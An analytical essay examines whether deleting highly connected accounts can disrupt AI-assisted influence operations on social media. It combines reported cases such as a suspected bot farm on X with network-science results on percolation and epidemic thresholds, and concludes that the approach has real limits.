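# Can removing the most connected accounts disrupt AI-driven influence operations?

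## The proposal and the premises it rests on

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it or how many people take part. On social media it usually runs on fake accounts, each posing as an independent person. The operation is AI-driven if language models write the posts, run the accounts, or both. Platforms fight such operations mainly by deleting accounts, and they may not have found every account when they start, so it matters which ones they delete first. Network scientists have found that many networks stay largely connected when they lose nodes at random but break into pieces when they lose the few nodes with the most links. A platform could apply this finding by deleting the most connected accounts first.

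### A bot farm on X

On 27 August 2026 the platform X announced that its safety team had found a suspected Chinese farm of about 200,000 accounts. According to the X statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, 200 of these accounts were posting in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". Their posts blamed AI data centres for rising household electricity prices and a strained grid, and some carried AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. X did not name the accounts, and Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* points out that it did not say what the other 199,800 were posting about. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) said it was unclear what action X would take against the farm.

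Engadget matched the sample images to an earlier report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). OpenAI had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The operators had used ChatGPT to produce short comments, comic strips, and code to automate logins across several platforms. They had also used it to polish internal work reports, which discussed backup accounts and ways to keep accounts separate so that platforms would not notice the coordination. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

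An outside check supports this. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched an archive of suspended accounts for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill searched for only one hashtag, so most of the farm remains unexamined, but the result fits an older pattern. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 got no likes, while the most successful one drew 31,303 engagements.

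To delete the 200,000 accounts in order of connectedness, X would have had to choose a measure of connection, because ranking them by followers, by reposts or by links to one another can produce different orders. X published none of this data. The accounts Linvill traced would tie for last in a ranking by reposts, but nobody outside X can tell whether other accounts in the farm had an audience.

### What AI adds

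Pastor-Galindo, Nespoli and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Operations in Social Networks*, define influence operations more broadly, as deliberate activities by threat actors to sway public opinion and manipulate decisions. This definition leaves out concealment, which matters for account removal because it gives the platform its grounds for acting. X suspends accounts under an authenticity policy, which does not cover a residents' group that campaigns against a data centre under its own name.

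Before language models, people had to write the content for influence operations. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake accounts on Twitter around the 2016 US election. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that 1% of users saw 70% of the IRA's content, and that the content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The paper uses the case to illustrate how relying on human labour limits an operation, because people write slowly and cannot test many variants.

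A model removes much of that labour. OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes a marketing company in the Philippines that used ChatGPT to analyse posts about national politics, suggest themes for replies, and write comments of up to ten words in bulk. Thousands of comments appeared on TikTok and Facebook, but none of those OpenAI found had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares.

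AI can also help run the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator with more than 100 bot accounts on X and Facebook. The operator gave each account a political persona and used Anthropic's model Claude to decide whether that persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic judged that the operator sought long-term engagement rather than virality.

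AI companies see how people use their own models but much less of what happens afterwards on the platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also stresses that operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. In all these cases, people direct the campaign with the help of a model. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes such campaigns from AI swarms, which are groups of agents that coordinate and adapt with some autonomy. AI probably matters to a plan to delete accounts mainly because it makes personas easier to create and maintain. If a model can keep up a hundred personas, losing one sets the operator back less than it did when an employee had spent months writing in its voice.

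### Originators and amplifiers

Accounts inside an operation do different jobs. An originator is an account whose own posts are widely reposted. An amplifier mainly reposts, likes or replies in order to make other accounts' posts more visible.

A network of pro-Chinese accounts on X shows the division. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) identified ten originators and 165 bot accounts that boosted them over one year. Most of the bots served a single originator. The three most boosted originators received 1,938, 1,418 and 1,381 reposts and quote-posts from the bots. The proposal is attractive because, on these figures, a platform could remove the source of everything the bots were boosting by deleting ten of the 175 accounts, under 6%. But the operators generated those reposts themselves with their own bots, and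 DFRLab thinks they probably bought the accounts from vendors. Posts by one of the leading originators averaged 4,065 views.

The division of roles can also be looser. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) describes an operation in which a "main" account posted a comment and other accounts replied to it, all using text from ChatGPT. The operators had often created the main account just for that post, so they would lose no history or following if it were removed.

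Accounts also change roles. *For Whom the Bell Trolls* (2018) looked at 38 IRA accounts active on the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. All but nine of their tweets that day were retweets, and some accounts that wrote their own material on other days seem to have switched to amplification for the referendum, though the data did not include every tweet. Whole operations differ in their mix of original posts and retweets. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) compares IRA accounts, which mostly produced original posts, with Iranian accounts whose output was 62–68% retweets.

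Amplification is common but far from universal. Pastor-Galindo and colleagues coded 80 foreign operations that targeted elections and referendums between 2014 and 2024. Of these, 97.5% introduced a narrative by posting content, and 48.8% tried to make such posts look more popular than they were.

### Three networks, six accounts

A network consists of nodes, here accounts, and the links between them. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above what is typical in its network. The cutoff is a matter of choice. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) counts an account as an "influencer", or hub of the operation, if it has more than ten incoming links, but that cutoff would not identify hubs among a newspaper's followers.

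Researchers build at least three kinds of network from the same accounts. The follower network links accounts by who follows whom, and an account's degree is usually its number of followers. The repost network links two accounts when one has reposted the other, and the link's weight is the number of reposts. The coordination network links accounts that behave too similarly to be plausibly independent.

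The coordination network takes some building, because no platform displays it. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) gives the usual recipe:

1. Choose a trace of behaviour, such as the images or links that accounts share.
2. Connect each account to the items it shared.
3. Drop the items and connect accounts directly, according to how much their items overlap.
4. Look for groups in the network that results.

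The method assumes that real users act more or less independently, which is not always true, since two strangers may share the same popular video. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) therefore shuffles the connections between accounts and items to estimate how much overlap chance alone would produce, and keeps only the pairs of accounts that overlap more than that.

An example with six accounts shows how far the three networks can diverge. A belongs to a real, popular commentator. B posts for an influence operation, and C, D and E are fake accounts that the same operators use to boost B. F belongs to an ordinary reader. The other five accounts all follow A, A follows B, and there are no other follow links. C, D and E each repost B ten times, always within seconds of one another. The commentator finds one of B's posts interesting and reposts it once. F reposts two of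 A's own posts.

| Account | Followers | Reposts received | Coordination links |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, real commentator | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B, originator | 1 | 31 | 0 |
| C, amplifier | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D, amplifier | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E, amplifier | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| F, real reader | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform deletes the most connected account in the follower network, it removes a real person's account. In the repost network, the most connected account is B, and deleting it leaves C, D and E free to boost someone else. In the coordination network, B has no links and the three amplifiers, C, D and E, tie for the most, so ranking by degree gives no reason to delete any one of them first.

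The example also shows that more links don't always bring more exposure. A's single repost shows B's post to F, but the thirty fake reposts reach nobody through the follower network, because C, D and E have no followers. The fake reposts can still raise the repost count under B's posts, and perhaps the posts' rank in people's feeds.

Real data show similar gaps. *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010) found that users with many followers do not necessarily get many retweets or mentions. *#DebateNight* (2018) estimated influence from retweets during a 2016 US presidential debate. The top 1% included an account with two followers, whose only tweet was retweeted 18 times, and a since-suspended account with no followers. The actor Seth MacFarlane, with 10.8 million followers, was in the top 0.01%, so follower count and estimated influence do overlap loosely.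 The gaps arise partly because people retweet few of the accounts they follow. In *Retweets Amplify the Echo Chamber Effect* (2022), roughly 90% of the users studied had retweeted fewer than a tenth of them.

### The six premises

The case for removing accounts in order of degree can be written as an inference from six premises.

1. A scale-free network breaks up when a small share of its nodes, the hubs, disappears.
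2. Social platforms have networks of that kind.
3. Breaking up the network, or taking away its hubs, cuts what users see.
4. The accounts that carry an AI-driven operation are hubs.
5. No dense cluster or community offers the messages another route.
6. Removed accounts stay gone.

Premise 1 is mathematical. In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with degree *k* falls roughly as *k* to the power of minus gamma, with gamma usually between 2 and 3. If gamma is 2.5, nodes with 1,000 links are about 316 times rarer than nodes with 100. This decline is slow enough to allow a few nodes with enormous degree. A network "breaks up" when its giant component disappears. The giant component is the connected part that holds a fixed share of all nodes however large the network grows. The removal threshold is the fraction of nodes one must remove before it disappears, and the robustness theorems give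 the conditions under which that fraction is small.

Researchers can also look for the break-up in data with a dismantling analysis, a simulation that deletes accounts in ranked order and measures what remains of the network after each deletion. *Effectiveness of dismantling strategies on moderated vs. unmoderated online social platforms* (2020) did this for networks of replies and mentions on Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated rival. The simulation deletes the user with the highest degree, recalculates everyone's degree, and repeats.

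Premise 2 is about real platforms, and simulations cannot support it because their designers choose the network. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (2026), for instance, tests scale-free networks among others. With no countermeasure, disinformation reached a peak infection rate of 0.965 in those networks, compared with 0.896 in a small-world network, where most links are local but paths are still short. Hubs helped disinformation spread in that model, but it spread nearly as far without them.

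Premise 3 is about what users see rather than the shape of the network, and it contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that deleting a hub removes whatever that account would have posted, which holds even if the network stays in one piece. The second is that breaking up the network limits exposure. This is a much bigger effect, but it occurs only to the extent that posts travel along the links in question, and often they don't. In the retweet study just mentioned, an average of 69% of a user's retweets came from accounts the user followed, so nearly a third came from elsewhere. Operators can also reach other accounts' audiences by replying to their posts. *Digital Yard Signs*, a report from Clemson University, describes a network on X whose accounts did nothing but reply to other people. They had 23.8 followers on average, most of them apparently fake, yet a typical reply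 got several dozen views.

Premise 4 applies the general result to the operation. If it fails while the first three hold, a platform could break up its own network and leave the operation intact. Premises 5 and 6 concern what happens after the removals. A community is a group of accounts with many links inside the group and few to the rest of the network, and a bridge account links communities, whatever its degree. After the hubs are gone, messages might keep circulating inside a community, or cross between communities through bridge accounts that rank low by degree. Operators can also prepare for deletion. *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) describes an operation built from main, retweet, backup and "sequel" accounts.

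The premises also have to be about the same network. Combining premise 2 from studies of followers with premise 4 from counts of reposts would be an easy mistake. Each might be true of its own network, but together they would prove nothing about either. In the six-account example, the hub that holds the follower network together (A) is a different account from the hub of the operation (B).

### Whose hubs?

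The meaning of premise 4 depends on which hubs the platform removes. They could be the operation's own best-connected accounts, such as B in the example or the ten originators that DFRLab found, or real, popular accounts that pass the operation's messages on, such as A.

The difference matters because many operations focus their effort on accounts they do not own. *Understanding the Communist Party of China's Information Operations* (2021) studied a network that Twitter had taken down and listed the 25 accounts its members mentioned most. Only three belonged to the network, so a ranking by mentions would have led Twitter mostly to accounts it had not judged to be part of the operation. Even the network's most followed members had too few followers to pass for influencers.

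To remove an operation's own hubs, a platform must first identify the fake accounts, which it does using the coordination network. It can then delete them for breaking its authenticity rules. Removing real hubs doesn't require this step if the platform selects accounts by degree alone, and it reaches accounts with real audiences, but their owners may have done nothing wrong. *Empirical Evaluation of Link Deletion Methods for Limiting Information Diffusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies found removing highly central nodes effective, and that on social media this means deleting influential users. Some researchers instead study deleting individual links.

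The second version would be hard to defend in the data-centre case. The operators illustrated real news reports about electricity auctions and joined an argument Americans were already having. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August 2026, which Axios cites, 61% of respondents opposed new data centres in their area. A popular account that shared one of the cartoons would most likely have belonged to someone who held that view.

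## What the robustness results establish

Premise 1, that a scale-free network breaks up when it loses a small share of its nodes, comes from physicists' work from around 2000. They studied idealised networks in which a node could be a router, a web page or a person, so the mathematics does not distinguish fake accounts from real ones. A threshold calculated for a whole platform describes the removal of the platform's most connected accounts, most of which would probably be real. Applying it to an operation's own hubs would require treating the operation's accounts as a separate network and checking that this network met the same conditions.

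### Simulated failures and attacks

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the homogeneous network, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes ended up close to the average of four links. The scale-free network grew one node at a time. Each new node linked to existing nodes with a probability proportional to the number of links they already had, so well-connected nodes kept gaining more. This procedure, usually called the Barabási–Albert model, gives a degree exponent (gamma) of 3.

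They then deleted nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected. In the scale-free network, deleting a random 5% of the nodes left the average path length between two nodes unchanged, but deleting the most connected 5% doubled it. The network fell apart once they had deleted about 18% of its nodes, starting with the most connected. Under random deletion, the main component shrank slowly as single nodes broke off.

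Deleting the most connected nodes first broke up the homogeneous network after about 28% of its nodes were gone, compared with 18% for the scale-free network. That difference is fairly modest. Scale-free networks stand out mainly for how well they survive random losses, and less for how much faster they break up under targeted deletion.

Two real networks gave lower figures. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each a group of routers under common management, deleting the most connected 2.5% of nodes more than tripled the average path length, and the network broke up at about 3%. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%. These figures are encouraging for the proposal, but neither network is a social platform, and removing 3% of the accounts on a platform with 500 million would mean removing 15 million.

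### When a giant component exists

The theory behind these simulations assumes that each node has a given number of links and that chance alone decides which nodes they join. The chance that a random link leads to a particular node with *k* links is proportional to *k*, because ten links lead to a node of degree 10 and only one leads to a node of degree 1. From that node, *k* − 1 other links lead onwards.

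Averaged over all links, the number of onward links is κ − 1, where

κ = mean squared degree / mean degree.

If nodes have more than one onward link on average, each step of the search finds more nodes than the last until the search has covered a fixed share of the network, but with fewer than one it soon runs out of nodes. The average number of onward links is κ − 1, so a giant component exists when κ exceeds 2.

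Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed proved a version of this condition in 1995. Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived it differently in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* in 2000 and used it to calculate what happens when nodes disappear. Squaring the degrees gives hubs great weight in κ. One account with 1,000 links adds as much to the sum of squares as 10,000 accounts with ten links each.

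Random removal is now easy to add. If a fraction *f* of the nodes disappears at random, each node that the search reaches is still there with probability 1 − *f*. The average number of onward links falls to (1 − *f*)(κ − 1), and the giant component disappears when this equals 1:

*f* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In a homogeneous random network, κ is the mean degree plus one, so with a mean degree of 4 the formula gives a threshold of 75% for random deletion. Albert and colleagues had reported a threshold of about 28% for their homogeneous network under both random and targeted deletion. Their figure for random deletion is inconsistent with the formula, so 28% is plausible only for targeted deletion.

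In a scale-free network with gamma below 3, κ has no upper limit. Nodes of degree *k* make up a share of roughly *k*^(−gamma), so they contribute roughly *k*^(2 − gamma) to the mean squared degree. Summed up to the largest degree *K*, these contributions grow as *K*^(3 − gamma), while the mean degree approaches a fixed value if gamma is above 2. Larger networks have larger hubs, so κ, the ratio of the two, rises with network size. As κ rises, 1/(κ − 1) falls towards zero and the removal threshold tends to 1.

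For gamma = 2.5 and a minimum degree of 1, the largest degree in a network of *N* nodes is about *N*^(2/3), and κ is about *N*^(1/3). On a platform with 500 million accounts, the most connected account would have about 630,000 links, and κ would be about 794. The platform would stay connected until random deletion had removed 99.87% of its accounts. Cohen and colleagues found that a network with gamma = 3.5 and the same minimum degree breaks up when random deletion has removed about 50% of its nodes.

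The 99.87% threshold depends on hubs being able to grow that large. *Network robustness and fragility*, by Callaway, Newman and colleagues, solves the case in which the number of nodes with a given number of links drops off steeply beyond about 100. With gamma again at 2.5, the threshold falls to 83%, which is still very high. Suspending obscure accounts such as those Linvill traced on X, even in bulk, should therefore have almost no effect on how well the remaining accounts are connected.

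### Deleting the most connected accounts first

*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) extended the argument to targeted removal. The minimum degree, *m*, is the number of links that the least connected nodes have. The calculation combines two effects of deleting the most connected fraction *f* of nodes.

1. The highest degree left in the network falls to *m* · *f*^(−1/(gamma − 1)).
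2. The deleted nodes take their links with them. The share of all link ends that belonged to them is *x* = *f*^((gamma − 2)/(gamma − 1)).
3. Because the wiring is random, the surviving nodes lose links just as they would if a random fraction *x* of nodes had disappeared. The random-removal formula therefore applies again, with *x* in place of *f* and with κ recalculated for a network without the deleted hubs.

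For most values of gamma, only a computer can solve the resulting equation, but gamma = 2.5 gives a quadratic. In that case *x* = *f*^(1/3), the highest remaining degree is *m*/*x*², and the recalculated κ is simply *m*/*x*. The condition for break-up becomes

(1 − *x*)(*m*/*x* − 1) = 1,

which rearranges to

*x*² − (2 + *m*)*x* + *m* = 0.

For *m* = 1, the relevant root is *x* = 0.382, and cubing it gives a threshold of 5.6%. For *m* = 2 and *m* = 3, the roots are 0.586 and 0.697, which give thresholds of 20.1% and 33.9%. Since *x* is also the share of link ends that the deletions destroy, these networks break up only after losing 38%, 59% and 70% of their link ends, respectively.

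The calculation treats degree as a continuous quantity, as if an account could have 1.3 followers. Dorogovtsev and Mendes objected in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"* that this seriously overestimates how much targeted damage a network can take. Their exact condition uses whole numbers and follows from the same search argument. Each link is assigned the number of onward links from the node at its end, or zero if that node has been removed. The network breaks up when this number averages one. The table shows both versions for gamma = 2.5 and a platform of 500 million accounts.

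| Minimum degree | Threshold, continuous degrees | Accounts to delete | Threshold, whole-number degrees | Accounts to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 27.9 million | 1.8% | 9.1 million |
| 2 | 20.1% | 100.5 million | 13.7% | 68 million |
| 3 | 33.9% | 169.5 million | 28.4% | 142 million |

Dorogovtsev and Mendes trace the discrepancy to dead ends, nodes with a single link. When the number of links per node follows a power law over whole numbers starting at 1, 75% of nodes are dead ends at a gamma of 2.5. Cohen and colleagues drew continuous values and rounded them to the nearest whole number, which makes only about 46% of nodes dead ends. A network with more dead ends has fewer alternative routes, so removing fewer nodes breaks it apart.

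Callaway and colleagues had already obtained exact results by a more general method. They let a node's probability of survival depend on its degree, then calculate the size of the giant component at every stage of the removal and the point at which it disappears. For gamma = 2.7 and a minimum degree of 1, they found that deleting the most connected 1% of nodes destroys the giant component. The continuous approximation gives about 4.3% for the same network, so here too it overstates how many nodes must be removed, by a factor of about four.

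The simulations are consistent with the table's estimates. The artificial network that broke up at 18% had a minimum degree of 2, and 18% is between the two estimates for that minimum degree, although the network's gamma was 3. The Internet map had a gamma of about 2.5 and many nodes with a single link. It broke up at 3%, which is between the two estimates for a minimum degree of 1.

The share of accounts a platform would have to delete to break up the network depends heavily on its least connected users. If most of them have a single link, a few per cent is enough. If everyone has at least three, the platform must delete more than a quarter of all accounts, and with a minimum of ten the continuous formula gives 73%. Premise 1, that the network breaks up after losing "a small share" of its accounts, is therefore true only of networks where many accounts have a single link.

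The platform would also have to delete accounts with surprisingly few links. In Callaway and colleagues' example, the giant component survives until no remaining node has more than about ten links. In the first row of the table, the platform has to delete every account with more than seven links by the continuous estimate, or more than about nine by the exact one. Few people would call an account with ten followers a hub. Callaway and colleagues used this result to settle a disagreement among earlier researchers, who had described the same data but disagreed about whether such networks were fragile or robust. Deleting a small share of the nodes is enough to destroy the giant component, but that share has to include nodes with few links.

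Even the lowest figure in the table, 9.1 million accounts, is about 45 times the size of the 200,000-account farm that X announced. That farm would make up 0.04% of a platform with 500 million accounts. Breaking up the platform's network to stop such an operation would mean deleting the accounts of millions of real people, including many with a dozen followers.

A platform might not need to break up the network completely, because paths between accounts lengthen before that point. Cohen and colleagues calculate that as the network approaches its threshold, the average distance between nodes in the giant component grows with the square root of the component's size, whereas in an intact network it grows only with the logarithm. A message that spreads by reposts would then need many more people to pass it on before it reached a distant reader. But in the simulation by Albert and colleagues,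 the average path doubled only after the most connected 5% of nodes were removed, which would be 25 million accounts on a platform of 500 million.

### Stopping the spread

Researchers have also studied how removing hubs affects things that spread from node to node, such as diseases. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied why computer viruses often lingered for months while infecting very few machines. They used a standard model in which each node is either healthy or infected. Infected nodes infect their healthy neighbours at one rate and recover at another, after which they can be infected again. The infection rate divided by the recovery rate is the spreading rate, λ. On a platform, an infected node would be an account that is currently passing on the operation's message.

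In older models, an infection dies out unless λ exceeds an epidemic threshold. To find this threshold, suppose that few nodes are infected and that a random link leads to an infected node with a small probability Θ. A node with *k* links is then infected with a probability of about λ*k*Θ. Because links lead to nodes in proportion to their degree, averaging this over all links gives λκΘ. The infection keeps going if λκΘ is at least as large as Θ, which puts the epidemic threshold at

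λ = 1/κ.

The ratio κ determines both whether a giant component exists and whether an infection can survive. When gamma is 3 or below, κ grows without limit as the network grows, so the epidemic threshold falls to zero. Intuitively, hubs have so many neighbours that they easily catch even a weak infection and then pass it on to many others.

Even when the threshold vanishes, a message that spreads very weakly persists in only a tiny share of accounts. In the Barabási–Albert model with a minimum degree of 3, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's formula gives about 7% of nodes infected when the spreading rate λ is 0.1, but only 0.25% when λ is 0.05. Real platforms are finite, so their threshold is low but not zero. For 500 million accounts, the same model gives a threshold of about 0.033, compared with 0.167 for a homogeneous network with the same mean degree.

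The obvious countermeasure is to immunise some nodes so that they can neither catch the infection nor pass it on. Deleting an account has the same effect on spreading. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found in *Immunization of complex networks* that immunising random nodes fails in scale-free networks. Random immunisation multiplies the effective spreading rate by the share of nodes left unprotected, and if the epidemic threshold is close to zero, even a much smaller rate is above it. On a map of the Internet, immunising a random 25% of nodes cut the number of infections by less than half.

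Immunising the hubs works much better than immunising nodes at random because it brings κ back down. In a simulated Barabási–Albert network with λ at 0.25, protecting the most connected 16% of nodes was enough to eliminate the infection. The approximate formula gives only 7%, so it underestimates the share needed at spreading rates this high. In a homogeneous network, choosing the best-connected nodes had no advantage over choosing at random, and eliminating the infection required protecting about 38% of nodes.

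Dezső and Barabási's *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* gives the epidemic threshold when every node above a chosen degree stays healthy. Applied to the 500 million accounts above, it makes removal look far more effective than the break-up calculation does. Only about 50,000 accounts would have more than 300 links, and removing them would raise the threshold from 0.033 to 0.072. Removing the 5 million accounts with more than 30 links would raise it to 0.13. A message with a spreading rate of 0.05 would persist on the full network but die out once the 50,000 most connected accounts were removed, even though the network would stay in one piece.

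This is probably the best theoretical argument for removing actual hubs, but it gives little support for removing the operation's originators. Once a message is established in this model, the share of infected nodes no longer depends on where it started, so deleting the first account to post it would come too late. The model is also a rough fit for social media, because it lets recovered accounts catch the same infection repeatedly. People rarely keep reposting the same cartoon, though they may well share new posts on the same theme.

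### What the results assume

These derivations rest on five assumptions:

1. Chance alone decides which nodes are linked, given how many links each node has.
2. Links have no direction.
3. Apart from the deletions, the network does not change.
4. Whoever deletes the nodes knows their degrees.
5. What matters is whether the network stays connected, or how far something spreads when a single contact can be enough to pass it on.

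**Random wiring.** The formulas use only the list of degrees, so they describe how networks with that list typically behave. Artime, Grassia and colleagues warn in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025) that such methods may not accurately predict how a particular network responds. They recommend methods that take the actual links as input, which a platform could supply. Wiring can change the answer considerably. According to *Structural robustness of networks with degree-degree correlations between second-nearest neighbors* (2024), networks in which well-connected nodes tend to link to one another can withstand both random and targeted removal. *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* reports that an epidemic threshold can reappear in scale-free networks where a node's neighbours are often linked to each other and degrees are correlated. Boguñá, Pastor-Satorras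 and Vespignani proved in *Absence of epidemic threshold in scale-free networks with connectivity correlations* that correlated degrees alone do not restore the threshold in networks without such clustering.

Even with random wiring, the rule that κ must exceed 2 can fail when one hub has far more links than the other nodes. Joos, Perarnau and colleagues (2016) give an example in *How to determine if a random graph with a fixed degree sequence*. A numerical version of their example has 10,201 nodes, one with 202 links and the rest with one each. κ is about 4.9, so the rule predicts a giant component. But the hub and its neighbours form a star of only 203 nodes, and the remaining 9,998 nodes form isolated pairs. The search argument fails because the average number of onward links is high only until the search finds the hub.

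Molloy and Reed's original theorem excludes such cases by limiting how fast the largest degree can grow with the network. The limit also excludes the scale-free networks in this section, whose hubs grow much faster. Joos and colleagues replaced the rule with one that covers nearly every list of degrees. They add up *k*(*k* − 2) node by node, from the least connected upwards, until the running total turns positive. A giant component exists if the nodes from that point on hold a fixed share of all link ends, not counting those of nodes with exactly two links. In the example, the hub alone holds 2%, and its share shrinks towards zero in larger versions of the same network. The targeted thresholds in the table are better supported than the random ones, because by the time the network breaks up, the deletions have removed every large hub and the original theorem applies.

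The six-account example in the previous section had directed links, as the follower networks of X and similar platforms do. A follower sees the posts of the account they follow, but that account may not see theirs. Albert and Barabási explain in *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* that a directed network has no unique division into components, because whether two nodes belong together can depend on where the search starts. They cite a survey of the web in which only 28% of pages could all reach one another by following hyperlinks. Direction also affects which accounts to delete. In the web simulation, the researchers deleted the pages with the most outgoing links because they could count those links from the page itself. Ranking accounts on a follower network by outgoing follow links would put people who follow thousands of others at the top, even if nobody follows them.

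These calculations assume a fixed network, in which nobody replaces a deleted node and its neighbours do not form new links. Albert and Barabási point out that real failures have knock-on effects. When a major router fails, for example, its traffic moves to other routers, which may become overloaded. On a platform, the followers of a deleted commentator can follow someone else, and operators can open new accounts. The thresholds above include neither response, so they describe the network immediately after the deletions.

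**Known degrees.** The attack model assumes that every node's degree is known. A platform meets this assumption easily for real hubs, because it has an exact follower count for every account. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, by Gallos, Cohen and colleagues, reports that even poor information would be enough. It varies how strongly a node's chance of removal depends on its degree. With gamma = 2.5, a network that would survive almost any random loss breaks up after losing about 25% of its nodes if each deletion has only a one-in-five chance of hitting the most connected 1%. With full knowledge of the hubs, it breaks up after losing about 7%. Dezső and Barabási similarly found that the epidemic threshold is no longer zero if nodes with more links are even slightly more likely to receive a cure.

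To remove an operation's own hubs, the platform must first identify them. Gallos and colleagues note that in terrorist or mafia networks, the best-connected members may be the hardest to identify, so removals fall mostly on people with few links. Operators who keep their accounts separate to avoid detection, as those in OpenAI's June report did, are trying to create the same situation. In a scale-free network, removals that favour poorly connected nodes are no better than random ones.

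The outcome measured in these results is connectivity, which Artime and colleagues describe as a minimal requirement for a system to function. That makes sense for a power grid, but a divided platform can still carry propaganda within each of its parts. Researchers also disagree on how small the largest connected component must be before the network counts as dismantled. Some stop at 1% of the original size and others at 10% or more. On a platform of 500 million people, 1% would still be a connected group of 5 million.

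The epidemic results assume simple contagion, in which one infected neighbour can be enough to infect a node. People may instead need to see several acquaintances share a claim before they share it themselves. *Compounding Vulnerability* (Cachero, 2026) simulates this with nodes that activate only when at least a certain fraction of their neighbours is active. At a fraction of 0.22, a node with four links needs one active neighbour, and a node with five needs two. Hubs need many more, so they are hard to activate and tend to stop a cascade.

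Cachero then deleted the most connected 10% of nodes from Barabási–Albert networks of 2,000 nodes. At a fraction of 0.22, the average cascade grew from 0.86% of the network to 23.1%. Cascades reached more than a tenth of the network in none of 1,000 trials before the deletions and in 377 afterwards. Cachero also tested keeping the hubs in place but letting a single active neighbour persuade them. Cascades then reached 96.5% of the network on average, so the hubs had limited cascades because they were hard to persuade.

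The effect appears only when the required fraction is between about 0.20 and 0.25. At 0.10, deleting the hubs cut the average cascade from 90% of the network to 43%, and above 0.25 cascades stayed tiny whether or not the hubs were deleted. The jump did not appear in the homogeneous networks that Cachero tested. An effect confined to a narrow range in a small artificial network is weak evidence about any real platform, but it shows that removing hubs can make a message spread further. The risk comes from removing real, popular accounts whose owners would have hesitated to share the message. Deleting an operation's own originators removes no such barrier, because they are already posting the message.

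## How far social media networks fit the model

Premise 2, that social platforms have scale-free networks, is a claim about the degree distribution, meaning how many accounts have each number of links. Premise 3, that breaking up the network or removing its hubs reduces what users see, also depends on who links to whom and how posts reach people. Researchers have measured whole platforms, so the hubs in their data are mostly real, popular accounts, and an operation's own hubs would barely show up.

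### The dispute over scale-free networks

Early network scientists often identified power laws by eye. As Holme recalls in *Rare and everywhere* (2019), they plotted degrees on logarithmic scales and called the result a power law if the line looked straight enough. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied formal tests to 928 networks from biology, technology, social life and other fields. Their procedure had three steps:

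1. Find the degree above which a power law fits best, and set aside all nodes below it.
2. Test whether the fit is statistically plausible.
3. Compare it with the fit of four other distributions.

Only 4% of the networks met the strictest standard, which requires a gamma between 2 and 3 and a power law that fits at least as well as the alternatives. Another 49%, including a collection of Facebook networks called Facebook100, showed no evidence of scale-free structure. No social network reached either of the top two categories. In 88% of all cases, a power law fitted no better than a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve. A log-normal network can also have hubs, but extremely large ones are rarer than under a power law.

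Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, consider this test too strict. Several processes shape a real network at once, so its degrees rarely follow an exact formula. Even preferential attachment, the best-known way to generate scale-free networks, doesn't produce a pure power law. They therefore added a factor to the formula that changes slowly as the degree grows, and estimated gamma in three ways. By this standard, 49% of 35 undirected networks had power-law degrees, and 82% of 49 directed networks had power-law degrees for incoming links, outgoing links or both.

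Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Voitalov and colleagues accept any network whose estimated gamma is below 5, but the theorem that a network survives almost any random loss applies only when gamma is below 3. Only 29% of their undirected networks met that condition. That is still well above Broido and Clauset's figure, though the two groups used different collections of networks.

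Voitalov and colleagues also argue that no statistical test can determine whether a finite network follows a power law. If a power law governs only the top 0.02% of nodes, for example, a network with fewer than 5,000 nodes may well contain none of them, so its data would not show the power law. Conversely, a distribution with a fixed upper limit can look like a power law until the network is large enough to reach that limit.

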